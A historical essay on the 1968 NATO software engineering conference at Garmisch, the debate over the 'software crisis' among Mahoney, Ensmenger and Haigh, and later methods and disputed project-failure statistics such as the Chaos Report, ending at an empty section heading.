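# The 1968 NATO conference at Garmisch and the software crisis as a model for AI engineering

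## What was said at Garmisch in October 1968?

From 7 to 11 October 1968, just over fifty computing experts from eleven countries met at Garmisch, in southern Germany, under the sponsorship of NATO's Science Committee. They came to discuss why large computer programs were so often late, over budget and unreliable, and did less than their makers had promised. Accounts of the software crisis, the claim that these problems were chronic, usually start with this meeting. The organisers called it a conference on "software engineering", a phrase that few people then used, by which they meant the effort to give programming the theory and practical discipline of the established branches of engineering.

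*Software Engineering*, the official report of the conference (Naur and Randell, 1969), printed the views of several people who did not accept that there was a crisis at all. Popular histories tend to present a tidier story, in which experts recognised a crisis and founded a discipline to end it. Historians have since questioned who attended and how far the trouble extended.

### Operating systems, compilers and larger machines

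A computer can carry out only very simple instructions, such as adding two numbers or fetching one from memory. A compiler translates what a person writes in a more convenient language, such as Fortran, into those instructions. An operating system starts and stops other programs, shares memory and processor time among them, and controls the tapes, discs and printers. Compilers and operating systems are both systems software, the programs that run or serve the computer itself. Application software does a user's work, such as payroll or accounting.

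The earliest machines ran one program at a time, and an operating system had little to do. By the mid-1960s manufacturers were building computers that could hold several programs at once (multiprogramming) or serve many people at separate terminals (time-sharing). The operating system then had to decide which program to run, keep each program out of the others' memory, and recover when one of them failed. The historian Misa (2025) reports in *Dynamics of Gender Bias in Software Engineering* that about 70 installations worldwide offered access of this kind in 1968. Customers also expected compilers for several languages, and manufacturers felt growing pressure to ship a full set with every new machine, as Haigh (2010) noted in *Dijkstra's Crisis*. Each piece of software had to work on many combinations of equipment.

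IBM's OS/360, the operating system for its System/360 family of computers, was a prominent example at the conference. An early release from 1966 had 1,043 modules and about 398,500 program statements, of which an assembler, two compilers and a sorting program made up 178,800. Edward David of Bell Telephone Laboratories told the conference that OS/360 had cost IBM over $50 million a year during its preparation and had taken at least 5,000 man-years (a man-year is one person's work for a year). David had the figures second-hand, from a remark by IBM's head, T. J. Watson.

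Customers did not see this bill directly. Randell (2018) recalled in *Fifty Years of Software Engineering* that manufacturers usually supplied systems software "free" with the hardware. Programmers wrote most applications for one site and one type of computer, and those applications depended on the systems software beneath them. A. d'Agapeyeff, who worked for a London software firm, drew the arrangement as an inverted pyramid, with the control programs at the bottom and all of a hospital's applications on top. The hospital had an expensive problem if the manufacturer replaced the control programs with a version that lacked some of the old one's functions.

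### The meeting and its title

NATO's Science Committee, made up of scientists from member countries, began discussing in early 1967 what it might do for computer science internationally. That autumn it set up a study group, which focused on software and late in the year recommended a working conference of about fifty people from manufacturers, universities, software firms and computer users. Naur and Randell explained that the group chose the phrase "software engineering" for being "provocative", because it implied that software needed the kind of foundations that engineers in other fields already had. *The 1968/69 NATO Software Engineering Reports* (Randell, 1996) credits the idea to Fritz Bauer, the Munich professor who chaired the meeting. Randell later said the title described "a requirement rather than a reality".

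Bauer did not invent the phrase "software engineering", although textbooks credit him with it. Meyer, in *The origin of "software engineering"*, found it in an August 1966 letter from Anthony Oettinger, president of the Association for Computing Machinery, to its members. Oettinger urged them to see themselves as belonging to an engineering profession, "be it hardware engineering or software engineering". Margaret Hamilton, who worked on the flight software for the Apollo missions, also promoted the term at MIT, though Misa found it unclear when she did so.

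By 1968 some people had also tried treating software as engineering, before the practice had that name, and had run into the limits of methods borrowed from hardware. In the 1950s the builders of SAGE, the American air-defence system, used phases and milestones from hardware engineering to organise a program of 1.1 million instructions. They planned for 100 programmers and ended up with more than 800, and the software was still a year late, according to *Software Engineering Approaches Before the Notion* (Hellige, 2006).

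### How the editors made the report

Peter Naur, of the Danish computer company Regnecentralen, and Brian Randell, then at IBM, edited almost everything that later writers quote from Garmisch. They stayed on in Germany for a week to draft the report. They had the working papers, most of which the participants had written in June, and notes of the discussions keyed to positions on the tape recordings. They used the notes and their own memories to find the passages they wanted, and transcribed only those.

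Naur wanted the main part of the conference report to be only quotations, but Randell persuaded him that short introductions and linking passages would help the reader. They arranged the material by topic, so remarks from different days can read as one conversation, and they left major disagreements open. Haigh compared the result to a Platonic dialogue. Doug McIlroy, a participant from Bell Laboratories, called it "a triumph of misapplied quotation!"

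The report shows signs of editing. It prints what is plainly the same remark by R. C. Hastings of IBM twice, but he works with "some fourteen large installations" near the front and "many" a hundred pages later. *Crisis, What Crisis?* (Haigh, 2010) pointed out that the phrase "software crisis" occurs only in the editors' own text, although speakers did argue over the word "crisis". The editors, Naur and Randell, also warned readers that the conference had concentrated on problems and tended to "understress the achievements of the field". The report is good evidence of which positions people took, but weaker evidence of their exact words or of how many people agreed with them.

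### The argument over "crisis"

A session on the Thursday began at nine in the evening and covered "Gaps between Intentions and Performance in Software". The editors combined it with part of the final plenary to form section 7.1 of the report, the source of most later quotations about the crisis.

David and A. G. Fraser of Cambridge University had written a position paper on what they saw as a widening gap between ambition and achievement in software. Software did less than its makers promised and cost more than they estimated, and what anyone could build fell well short of what seemed ultimately possible. This alarmed them because more and more depended on software. A fault in a large system could be a matter of life and death for individuals, for the passengers of a vehicle and ultimately, they thought, for nations.

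Hastings complained of an "aura of gloom". He said the installations he knew ran OS/360 for sophisticated work at lower cost than ever before, and their users seemed reasonably satisfied. Hastings worked for IBM, which made OS/360, so he was not a neutral witness. But John Buxton, a professor at Warwick, also said that 99 per cent of computers worked tolerably well, and thought this too obvious to need stating. Nobody had counted, so the figure was only a manner of speaking. Buxton was concerned about the remaining "sensitive edge", where failure would matter a great deal to society.

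Kenneth Kolence, of the Californian firm Boole and Babbage, disliked the word "crisis" because he found it "very emotional". He said that sorting routines and payroll programs were not in crisis, but that certain classes of large system required more than existing theories and methods could provide, and nobody should expect those to be easy. Douglas Ross of MIT replied that someone having a heart attack is "still very much in a crisis", even if their arms, legs and digestion are sound.

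Ross and Kolence largely agreed on the facts, since both placed the trouble in large systems and accepted that much else worked. Ross's comparison to a failing heart holds only if the healthy parts depend on the failing one. A payroll program does not depend on an air traffic control system, which supports Kolence. But it does depend on the operating system beneath it, as in d'Agapeyeff's pyramid, and this supports Ross. Even so, Hastings's users were apparently getting their work done on the same system that Alan Perlis of Carnegie-Mellon University called "disappointing".

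Randell proposed a stricter test than user satisfaction. He asked whether any of the good systems were good enough to be trusted where a failure of a few seconds could threaten someone's life. Perlis asked whether the group was exaggerating and whether bad software was really that important to society. Randell conceded that his own view might be too pessimistic, but he worried that people had oversold what software designers could do.

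### Research sold as production

David and Fraser put much of the blame on what they called the "telescoping" of research, development and production. In other industries, research establishes whether an idea can work, development turns it into a reliable design, and production delivers it to customers. Software makers ran all three as a single project and fixed the delivery date before anyone knew whether the idea would work. David and Fraser wrote that this led to late schedules, extensive rewriting, many bugs and a product too unwieldy to maintain.

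H. A. Kinslow, a consultant, gave the example of TSS/360, a time-sharing system that IBM had committed itself to deliver within eighteen months. The commitment relied on some hardware that existed only as a proposal at MIT and some that did not quite work at IBM's own research centre. Kinslow said no engineer would build a bridge of unprecedented span, from new materials, for a kind of traffic never seen before. Buxton thought salesmen made the problem worse by presenting research to the customer as an ordinary production job.

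David said that estimates for tasks similar to earlier ones were in many cases accurate to within 10 to 30 per cent, but that estimates for tasks involving new concepts were likely to be too low by a factor of 2.5 to 4. He was speaking from experience and cited no survey. Robert McClure of Southern Methodist University had a little data, a chart of three Fortran compilers written by one group, whose estimates became more reliable with practice.

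F. Genuys of IBM France pointed out that one cannot always tell beforehand which jobs are new. McClure replied with a strict standard. He said that if a program is different, it is research, even if it is only meant to run faster, and by that standard much commercial software was research.

McClure thought that any research and development organization had the same trouble with dates and budgets, and that the software industry brought it on itself by refusing to re-engineer last year's model. A gap between what is promised and what is delivered can open without the programs getting worse. Users of the IBM 7090 had worked happily for years with a limited operating system, while buyers of the newer SDS Sigma 7 complained loudly about a substantially better one because the manufacturer had promised far more.

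Kinslow and Ross both warned against settling the whole specification before building. Kinslow said that designers with a deadline leave gaps to fill later, then 200 people start writing code, and by the time the designers understand the problem it is too late to change anything. Ross called the habit of specifying a system and then building it "the most deadly thing in software", because the specification reflects the designers' ignorance before they started.

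### Harr's figures from the telephone exchange

J. A. Harr of Bell Laboratories presented the most detailed figures. They came from Bell's No. 1 Electronic Switching System, a computer-controlled telephone exchange that was meant to be out of service for no more than two hours in forty years. Harr listed four of its programs. His figures cover the work from design to a checked, working program, and a "word" is one unit of the computer's memory.

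| Program | Programmers | Man-years | Words | Words per man-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operational | 83 | 101 | 52,000 | 515 |
| Maintenance | 60 | 81 | 51,000 | 630 |
| Compiler | 9 | 17 | 38,000 | 2,230 |
| Translation data assembler | 13 | 11 | 25,000 | 2,270 |

The operational program took 101 man-years for 52,000 words, or about 515 words per man-year. The compiler took 17 man-years for 38,000 words, or about 2,230 words per man-year, more than four times the rate. If effort depended only on length, the compiler would have taken about 74 man-years.

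The most likely explanation is that these were different kinds of work. The operational program ran on the exchange's own hardware, where it had to respond to telephone traffic as it came in and keep running despite errors. Harr's group assumed that the program would still contain errors when it went live, and it did. The compiler ran on a general-purpose computer and didn't have to handle live calls. This supports Kolence's view that the difficulty lay in certain classes of system. It also counts against any simple rule that systems software was the hard part, since a compiler is systems software and this one was written quickly.

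But the table cannot show what caused the difference. The operational program had 83 programmers and the compiler nine, so some of the difference may come from the effort of keeping 83 people in agreement. Buxton thought that more than twenty programmers on a project was usually disastrous. The two groups may also have differed in ability, and David said that programmers varied more in performance than people in other fields. A word of one program may have taken more thought than a word of another. Harr did not count the errors left in each program, and four programs from a single project are a small sample.

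### Evolution, restraint and spare parts

Most of the proposed remedies required patience. Perlis saw hope in evolving new systems from the good, somewhat limited ones that already existed, but none in designing another airline reservation system from scratch. Kinslow, after eighteen years in the business, wanted "just once" to do the same thing again. David suggested first building a subset of the system that four or five people could finish within a year, and then adding to it. Fraser had worked on a project of roughly this kind, in which experience with each stage guided the next, and the team had made major design changes three times. Perlis warned against concluding that only small groups could build software, because some systems would need hundreds of people and the field had to learn how to organise them.

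Stanley Gill of Imperial College saw no "swift and sure way" to improve the technology. He advised those in charge of large projects not to make demands far beyond its present state unless they could tolerate very considerable risks, and the editors closed the debate with that advice. The advice is sensible but not always easy to follow, since Buxton had pointed out that European air traffic was growing so fast that an automated control system was urgently needed, whatever the state of the art.

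McIlroy made a more ambitious proposal, for an industry that would sell standard software components from a catalogue, as other firms sold screws and resistors. Programmers, he said, were "crofters" beside the industrialists who made hardware, because they built every part afresh. His example was the routine that computes the sine of an angle. Buyers might want any of ten levels of precision, two ways of representing numbers, five ranges of input and three degrees of protection against bad data, which makes 300 different routines. A company that wrote them one at a time would go broke. McIlroy proposed writing a few general models and generating the variants automatically, fixing most of the choices at the time of sale, so that generality a buyer did not need would not slow the routine or take up memory.

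Several listeners liked McIlroy's proposal, and several doubted it would work. D'Agapeyeff observed that manufacturers had given more attention to file handling than to any other package, yet he knew of hardly any major system that relied solely on the standard version. For small parts, he thought a good description would be more useful, since the code took so little time to write. Fraser had built a file-management generator of the sort McIlroy wanted. It could produce far more than 300 different systems, and there was "no question of testing all of these".

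A catalogue would also need prices, but manufacturers then gave away most systems software with the machine. On the evening after McIlroy's lecture, the participants argued for more than three hours about whether to charge for software separately. A large majority favoured charging separately, and IBM began to do so the following year.

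## Was there a software crisis, and for whom?

Historians have disagreed about whose crisis people were arguing over at Garmisch. Michael Mahoney, a Princeton historian of science, linked the talk of crisis to a new field's search for a model to follow. Nathan Ensmenger saw a long struggle between companies and their programmers. Thomas Haigh thinks the crisis belonged to a small group of researchers, and that later writers extended it to people who had hardly heard of it. Ensmenger recalled in *Histories of Computing* (2011), a notice of Mahoney's collected essays, that he had studied with Mahoney in graduate school. Haigh edited those essays.

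### Borrowed models

Mahoney brought the crisis into the scholarly history of computing. In a 1988 article he wrote that one large project after another had run late and over budget in the late 1960s, and he called the resulting sense of crisis "pervasive throughout the industry". He planned a book on how the crisis had come about but never finished it, and became more interested in how software engineers imagined their own field. In *Finding a History for Software Engineering* (2004), he argued that they were looking for a "usable past", a history that would support their idea of what software engineering should be. They took their models for the field from science, engineering, industry and the professions.

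The choice of model had practical consequences. If programming is applied mathematics, a program resembles a theorem, and its author should be able to prove that it meets its specification. The work then needs a few people with extensive mathematical training. Mahoney wrote that the call for software engineering "meant to some the reduction of programming to a field of applied mathematics". The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra came close to this view and spoke at Garmisch of the "mathematical engineer". According to Hellige's *Software Manufaktur* (2019), the phrase came from a German and Dutch tradition, and American participants thought it a contradiction in terms.

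The assembly line implies a different discipline, in which quality comes from standard parts and inspection, most workers need to understand only their own piece, and the people who organise the line matter most. Mahoney examined this model in *The roots of software engineering* (1990). McIlroy's catalogue of components fits it, as does the suggestion by Robert Bemer of General Electric that programmers might one day work in a "machine-controlled production environment". Some people wanted both models at once. Bauer, the chairman, thought of software systems as mathematical structures whose layers would imply a plan for producing them industrially.

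The managers of SAGE, the air-defence system, had already tried to organise programming like an assembly line. They divided the program into blocks so that the programmers would hardly need to talk to one another. But a change to one block forced changes in others, and eventually about half of the 800 programmers were doing nothing but adjusting programs. The managers had to let the teams talk again, as Hellige recounts. More fundamentally, the comparison is weak because an assembly line makes the same object many times, while a finished program can be copied with almost no effort, so most of a programmer's work is closer to design than to manufacturing.

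The mathematical model has a gap too. A proof that a program meets its specification doesn't show that the specification is right, which was Ross's worry at Garmisch.

Haigh complained that Mahoney's articles rely on long quotations from a few eloquent researchers and offer no evidence of what programmers did or how the field developed after 1968. This seems right, but it weakens Mahoney's claim of an industry-wide crisis more than his claims about the models Dijkstra and McIlroy had in mind, for which their own words are good evidence.

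### Programmers and their managers

Most programmers in the 1960s worked inside banks, insurance companies, manufacturers and government offices, on payroll, accounting and similar tasks, which their employers called data processing. Ensmenger focused on these organisations because they were by far the largest users of computers.

In his 2001 dissertation he argued that programming was in a labour crisis by the early 1960s. He treated new tools for automating programming, campaigns to make it a profession and new ways of managing programmers as attempts to solve or take advantage of that crisis. He wrote that middle managers could use talk of a software crisis to give "an unflattering image of the computer specialist". In an article of the same year he argued that software engineering was appealing because it was flexible enough for managers, manufacturers, academics and working programmers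 each to find something they wanted in it.

The claim about factory methods comes from *Software as Labor Process*, a chapter Ensmenger wrote with William Aspray (2002). They chose their sources to counter what they saw as a traditional bias towards management's point of view. They called the Garmisch conference perhaps the earliest and best-known attempt to reorganise software production along the lines of manufacturing. They drew on the sociologist Philip Kraft, who had applied to programmers the Marxist argument that employers break skilled work into simple steps to take control of it from the workers.

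Ensmenger's book, *The Computer Boys Take Over* (2010), is broader. He describes computer specialists as standing between the machine and the organisation that had bought it, and attracting much of the opposition to computers. Programmers thought of their work as a craft, academics wanted theory and managers wanted routine, and these aims conflicted. Haigh's 2010 criticisms concern the dissertation, the article and the chapter, not the book.

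Haigh makes two good arguments against a simple story of deskilling. First, once programmers could reduce a task to fixed steps, they could usually give it to the computer, so the dullest jobs tended to disappear rather than become production-line work for programmers. The assembler, a program that turns symbolic instructions into machine code, had already replaced the specialists who did that work by hand. Second, software engineering could also threaten managers, because many of its advocates wanted qualified engineers to run projects instead of generalists.

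Still, some people in the industry wanted the kind of control Ensmenger describes before 1968. Hellige quotes Robert Head of IBM, who argued in 1963 that good specifications would let a large project use inexperienced staff and would limit informal talk among programmers, which he thought could "seriously impair productivity". James Martin, also of IBM, wrote in 1965 that simple programming mechanisms should come before "individual brilliance". Both were writing about large systems that had to respond immediately, such as airline reservation systems, so it is unclear how far their advice reached ordinary payroll departments.

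### The quarrel over Algol 68

Haigh set out his own reading in two 2010 drafts, which he circulated for discussion at project meetings. The planned book never appeared, but he later restated the main argument in *Assembling A Prehistory for Formal Methods*. He begins with Algol, a programming language that an international committee had been designing since 1958. The 1960 version was very influential, and many leading computer scientists made their names by working on it. From 1962 the committee was Working Group 2.1 of the International Federation for Information Processing (IFIP).

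In 1965 the group rejected a draft by Niklaus Wirth for the next version and chose a much more radical design by Adriaan van Wijngaarden. Wirth's draft later became the basis of the successful language Pascal. Tony Hoare, who was on the losing side, later called van Wijngaarden's design "incomplete and incomprehensible". Wirth and Naur resigned shortly after a meeting in May 1968. In December, two months after Garmisch, the group approved the new language, Algol 68.

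Dijkstra drafted a one-page minority report, which seven members signed. He wrote little about the many flaws in Algol 68's features. He complained mainly that programmers now faced tasks of a completely different scale and needed a tool that would help them in "the reliable creation of sophisticated programs". By that standard, he thought Algol 68 was already obsolete. Haigh noticed how close this was to the agenda of the NATO conference, and concluded that its organisers had come from the dissident faction of the Algol project.

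Haigh's counts partly support this. Of the 53 full participants at Garmisch, 28 had contributed to Algol. But he counted generously, including anyone who had built an Algol compiler, published a suggested improvement to the language or designed another language explicitly inspired by it. Algol was the most prestigious collaboration in computer science, so almost any gathering of systems software researchers would have included many contributors by this definition. The count shows which community met at Garmisch, but not that a faction was in charge.

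Haigh identified eleven dissidents, who had signed the minority report, resigned or circulated their own denunciations. Eight of them attended at least one of the two NATO conferences (the second was in Rome in 1969). Van Wijngaarden attended neither. Naur and Randell, who edited the Garmisch report, were both dissidents.

Bauer fits less well, because he was a founder of Algol but not among the eleven, and he had aims of his own. According to Hellige, he believed that Europe could make up in software for the American lead in hardware, and he hoped to bring a planned NATO computing institute to Germany, preferably Bavaria. The NATO study group had chosen its subject a year before the minority report, so the dissidents probably influenced how people remember the conference more than they influenced the decision to hold it.

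In December 1968 the Algol committee also voted to set up a group on programming methodology, IFIP Working Group 2.3, and ten of the eleven dissidents joined it. The group first met in Oslo the following July. Members met by invitation for five days at a time. They avoided votes and reports, and usually kept no minutes. They worked on proofs of correctness, languages that would support better methods, and structured programming, a disciplined way of building a program so that its author can reason about it.

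Haigh considers this group a more successful attempt at the same agenda than the NATO conferences. It clearly did better at keeping a research community together, since NATO held no third conference and Dijkstra called the one in Rome "a five-day torture". But Haigh also quotes a later chairman of the group's parent committee, who recalled that people inside IFIP had considered it "an elite discussion group with no output". The members answered this with a volume of reprinted papers. The group succeeded among researchers, and Haigh does not claim that it changed how most people programmed.

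### Who was missing

Haigh's strongest evidence against Ensmenger is the list of participants. He counted 24 people from universities at the 1968 conference (21 in his earlier draft, which sorted people differently) and none from an industrial company outside computing. There were also no managers responsible for a corporation's application programs, no one from a bank or an insurance company, and no specialists in database systems, which were then becoming an important kind of software. When Perlis asked McIlroy why his components did not include business file handling, McIlroy replied that it was "an area that I don't know about".

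Even the makers of the most troubled systems were mostly absent. OS/360 comes up in 16 paragraphs of the conference report, more than any other software, but none of the participants seems to have helped build it, apart from work on the programming language PL/1. Frederick Brooks, who had managed the project, did not attend. IBM sent several people, all from its research centres and laboratories except Hastings, the man who complained about the gloom.

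"Software" was also a narrower word then. In 1962 the manufacturer Honeywell told customers that the three basic kinds of software were assembly systems, compilers and operating systems. A payroll program that a company had written for itself often did not count as software. By 1968 people were using the word more broadly, but the speakers at Garmisch still mostly meant systems software. A historian who takes their remarks to be about all programming will therefore see a much larger crisis than the speakers described.

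Data processing had troubles of its own, and Haigh collected many examples. General Electric's appliance plant in Louisville began running its payroll on a computer in 1954, and the project became notorious for being late, over budget and incomplete. In 1961 a magazine announced a "Crisis in Machine Accounting", which was about punched-card equipment. The American Management Association warned of an "information crisis" in 1963. By 1968 many firms had tried to combine all their records in one system for managers, and that year *Fortune* and the consultants McKinsey began to publicise the failures. None of this came up at Garmisch, and as late as 1975 a writer in the data processing press remarked that few managers in the field had heard of Dijkstra.

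These examples also help defend Ensmenger's account. Businesses were complaining about computer projects and the people who ran them well before 1968, so the evidence of their complaints doesn't depend on who attended Garmisch. Haigh is right that the writers usually blamed management and organisation rather than software itself. But disputes over who should run the computer department are about control, which is Ensmenger's subject.

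The best example came later, in 1974, when Richard Nolan of Harvard Business School argued that every firm's computer department would grow until its costs ran out of control, and that senior managers would then have to impose formal planning, strict budgets and, if necessary, dismissals. Nolan called this a crisis too. He had first based the theory on only three firms, so it is weak evidence of what companies in general experienced. It does show the kind of advice managers were getting, which did not depend on the conference of compiler writers at Garmisch.

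The conflict Ensmenger describes therefore still stands after Haigh's objection, but Garmisch can no longer be treated as its turning point. The term "software crisis" also becomes less useful the more it covers. If it includes operating systems, the shortage of programmers, failed accounting projects and disputes over office authority, from the 1950s onwards, it no longer refers to any particular event.

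### How the crisis became famous

The phrase "software crisis" appears just once in the Garmisch report, but the editors of the Rome conference report took it up. In their introduction, which Randell thinks he probably drafted, they called the realisation of the crisis the main outcome of Garmisch. The speakers at Rome did not use the phrase, although Dijkstra said that "there is a crisis".

Haigh argues that the phrase "software crisis" became widely known through "The Humble Programmer", Dijkstra's 1972 Turing Award lecture. Dijkstra used the phrase four times, and said that talking of a software crisis had been "blasphemy" until a few years earlier, when people first openly admitted to one at Garmisch. Haigh proposes that historians describe the crisis as one that Dijkstra, in 1972, proclaimed had been declared in 1968.

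The history in the lecture was wrong. Herb Grosch, a well-known figure in the industry, complained in print in 1961 of "gross failures to meet schedule" in almost every package of systems software. Hellige dates complaints of a software crisis to 1961 and 1962, when operating systems were already spectacularly late. He thinks the organisers of Garmisch greatly exaggerated the crisis and then offered their own remedies.

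He also found that they ignored what engineers on military projects had already learned. William Hosier, who had worked on SAGE, warned in 1961 that nobody could foresee the whole structure of a large program, and that it had to evolve through experiment. In 1967 Perry Rosove recommended keeping the user involved at every stage. Software engineers took up such ideas again much later, often treating them as new.

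The lecture's influence is harder to measure. Haigh found only 11 publications in the Association for Computing Machinery's digital library that mentioned both NATO and "software engineering" by January 1971, and 12 more in 1972 alone. But the association printed the lecture in October 1972, so most of that year's papers were probably under way before it appeared. Haigh also counted mentions of the conference, not of the crisis. The lecture still probably did more than the report to spread the phrase "software crisis", because the association sent it to all its members.

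To Dijkstra, the crisis was that companies had failed to see that programming was mathematical and were hiring many people who could not do it. In a 1977 letter he wrote that good programming was "probably beyond the intellectual abilities of today's 'average programmer'", and he hoped that a better-qualified generation would gradually replace the existing one.

His own experience encouraged him. He had helped write an Algol compiler in eight months with less than three man-years of work, while IBM's Fortran compiler was rumoured to have taken 300 man-years. Even if the rumour was true, a small team's success with a compiler does not show that a small team could have written OS/360. Albert Endres of IBM, who had been at Garmisch, later called the crisis "an exaggeration that theorists had constructed to justify their work".

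Historians have done more to keep the phrase "software crisis" alive than the pioneers of software engineering have. Haigh compared two books published within months of each other. The phrase appears 30 times in a 283-page collection organised by historians, but he could not find it in a 728-page volume by pioneers, although they mentioned Algol on 64 pages.

### Common ground

Mahoney, Ensmenger and Haigh all accept that some large projects were in serious trouble. OS/360 eventually did most of what IBM had promised, but TSS/360 went worse. IBM reportedly put a thousand programmers on it, then cancelled it before any official release. For the people building systems like these, "crisis" was a reasonable word. Data processing departments had chronic problems too, but they usually described them in other terms and looked elsewhere for help.

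The three historians also agree that the people who spoke of a crisis generally had a remedy to offer. Dijkstra's was mathematics, and for many managers it was closer supervision. The term "software engineering" could name either, which helped it spread and made it hard to define. Thirty-six years after Garmisch, Mahoney described the field as "an enterprise that is still in the process of defining itself".

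## What did software engineering become, and did it solve the problem?

In October 1969 about sixty people met near Rome for a second NATO conference on software engineering. The organisers wanted a detailed study of techniques, but the participants could not agree on which techniques mattered. *Software Engineering Techniques* (Buxton and Randell, 1970), the official report, described a "communication gap" between people who ran large projects and people who studied programming in universities. It called the discovery of this gap the most important result of the meeting.

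Christopher Strachey, an Oxford computer scientist, blamed both academics and managers. He said academics had refused for years to admit that commercial data processing had any intellectual interest, and that their own software was amateur work that collapsed when its author left. Managers, he said, still ran huge projects on methods half as old as the field. Strachey wanted a pilot project large enough to have real management problems but small enough to risk on new methods. Roger Needham of Cambridge asked how large that was, and nobody could say.

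David, who had also spoken at Garmisch, doubted that a demonstration would convince anyone, because it would cost too much and be hard to generalise from. He saw a "profound lack of evidence and hard data about real cases". The same technique succeeded on one project and failed on another, and nobody had established why.

The organisers also hoped to persuade NATO to fund an International Software Engineering Institute, a plan that Randell later called their "hidden agenda". Two sessions on the proposal met with so much scepticism that it went no further. Tom Simpson of IBM wrote a satire about an institute for "Masterpiece Engineering", which rated painters by their brush strokes per day. The organisers persuaded the editors to leave the satire out of the report. Randell noticed that some people in Rome had begun to talk about software engineering "as if the subject already existed", and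 he avoided the term for the next ten years.

### Many methods, none of them best

Software engineering did become a subject of its own, though it didn't form around any technique from Rome. It had an international conference from 1975, according to *Information Systems and Software Engineering* (2024), and later an official body of knowledge and a model undergraduate curriculum. David Parnas, one of its leading researchers and sharpest critics, thought the best definition of the field was "the multi-person development of multi-version programs". He credited this definition to Randell, who looked for evidence of having said it and found none.

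The definition explains most of what the field came to include. If many people write a program, someone has to divide the work, estimate the cost and manage the schedule. If the program has many versions, the team needs a version control system, which records every change so that programmers don't overwrite each other's work and can return to an earlier state. The team also has to retest what used to work and keep finding out what users need, which is called requirements analysis.

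Parnas's best-known idea, from 1972, was a way to stop changes from spreading through a program as they had in SAGE. He argued that each part should reveal only what other parts need to use it, and hide how it works. A programmer can then rewrite the inside of one part without changing the rest.

*Splitting the Difference* (Shapiro, 1997) traces 25 years of such proposals through professional and trade journals. Repeatedly, someone announced a best method, others attacked it, and the more pragmatic writers settled on a mixture. Shapiro thought no single method could have won, because a tool designed for one kind of problem helps a great deal with that problem but little with others, while a general tool helps a little with everything. Complexity was also hard to capture in a single measure. In 1976 Thomas McCabe proposed one based on the number of basic paths through a program, and two years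 later other researchers pointed out that lowering one kind of complexity often raised another.

The fiercest dispute was over whether programs could be proved correct. Testing can cover only a tiny share of the possible inputs and paths in a large program, so Hoare, Dijkstra and others wanted to prove mathematically that programs met their specifications. In 1979 Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Garmisch attendee Alan Perlis argued that this could not work as it does in mathematics. They said mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read the proof, use it and find its mistakes, and that nobody would do this for a long, tedious proof about a billing system. Leslie Lamport replied that a theorem's correctness depends on whether it follows from the axioms, not on a "general election".

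Lamport was right about what makes a theorem true, but DeMillo and his colleagues asked why anyone should believe that a particular proof has no errors. Another critic, W. D. Maurer, suggested having computers produce complete formal proofs, which partly answers that question. The older problem remains that the specification may be wrong. A 1975 study of software errors found that a significant number came from incomplete or mistaken specifications.

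Another hope was to have several teams write the same program independently and use the majority answer. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in 1986 and found that independently written versions failed on the same inputs surprisingly often. Some parts of a problem are harder than others, and different people make mistakes on the same parts.

Opinion about how to schedule projects also moved towards mixing approaches. The usual plan, the waterfall, went from specification to design to code in sequence, the habit Ross had attacked at Garmisch. In a small experiment in 1984, Barry Boehm and two colleagues compared it with building a rough prototype first. The teams that prototyped produced smaller programs that were easier to use, and did so with less effort, but the programs written from specifications were more coherent and robust. In Boehm's "spiral" model of 1988, managers choose between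 such approaches at each stage, according to which risks are greatest.

Shapiro relied on what people wrote in journals, mostly American and British, which is better evidence of how the arguments went than of which methods worked. "Use a mixture" is also hard to refute unless someone says which mixture suits which project. Shapiro accepted this and thought the main remaining task was to find a basis for choosing.

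### Counting the failures

Twenty-five years after Rome, the data David had asked for were still poor. *Software's Chronic Crisis* (Gibbs, 1994) reported that for every six large systems that went into operation, two were cancelled. The average project overran its schedule by half, and about three quarters of large systems did not work as intended or went unused. Denver's new airport was standing empty because of errors in its baggage software, at a cost of $1.1 million a day. The planners had contributed to the delay by ordering $20 million of changes to the baggage system long after construction began.

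Gibbs also described a five-level scale for rating how well organisations controlled their programming. About 75 per cent of the 261 organisations rated by then were on the lowest level, with no formal process and no measurements. A division of Raytheon that had scored badly spent $1 million a year on inspection, testing and training, and reported saving $7.80 for every dollar spent and more than doubling its productivity. This is encouraging, but the company was reporting on its own programme, and companies that tried the same thing and saved nothing had less reason to publish.

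The most quoted figures on project outcomes came from the Standish Group, a consultancy. Its 1994 *Chaos Report* drew on a survey of 365 IT executives. The report classed only 16.2 per cent of projects as successful, meaning on time, on budget and with every feature first specified. Another 52.7 per cent were "challenged" and 31.1 per cent were cancelled. The report put the average cost overrun at 189 per cent.

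In *How Large Are Software Cost Overruns?*, Jørgensen and Moløkken found that Standish had described this last figure in three incompatible ways. In one version, challenged projects overran their estimates by 189 per cent. In another, they cost 189 per cent of the estimate, an overrun of only 89 per cent. A third version included cancelled projects, but Standish did not explain how it measured overruns on projects that were never finished.

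Standish's own breakdown fits the smaller number. About 77 per cent of responses reported overruns of 100 per cent or less, and only 4.4 per cent reported more than 400 per cent. Even if every response below that top group were at the upper end of its range, the top group would need an average overrun of more than 1,900 per cent to bring the overall average up to 189 per cent.

The sample was doubtful too. According to a later Standish document, the firm had asked executives to "share failure stories". When Jørgensen and Moløkken asked how it chose its projects, Standish replied that telling them would be like giving away its business. The two researchers did not claim to have proved Standish's figure wrong, but three earlier surveys, from 1984, 1988 and 1992, had each found an average overrun of 33 or 34 per cent. *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation*, by Moløkken and Jørgensen,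 concluded that 60 to 80 per cent of projects ran over in effort or time, and that overruns in most surveys averaged 30 to 40 per cent.

Standish's definition of success is also flawed because it measures only how well people estimated, as Eveleens and Verhoef argued in *The Rise and Fall of the Chaos Report Figures* (2010). A team that doubles all its estimates will look more successful without writing better software.

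Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues found in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overrun* (2022) that overruns across 5,392 projects follow a power law, in which enormous values are rare but much more common than on a bell curve. A small survey, such as the 1992 one of 89 projects, can easily miss them. Most projects of the period probably ran over by moderate amounts, while a few ran over disastrously. This is close to what David had said at Garmisch about familiar and unfamiliar tasks.

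None of these surveys shows how much software engineering helped, because there is no comparable survey from the time of Garmisch and projects had grown enormously since then. In *Apocalypse no! (Part 2)*, Meyer (2013) wrote that the field had made "tremendous progress" and objected to people who slandered it to sell their products and services. Shapiro also saw a drastic improvement, but thought that rising ambitions had offset much of it.

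### Reliable without proof

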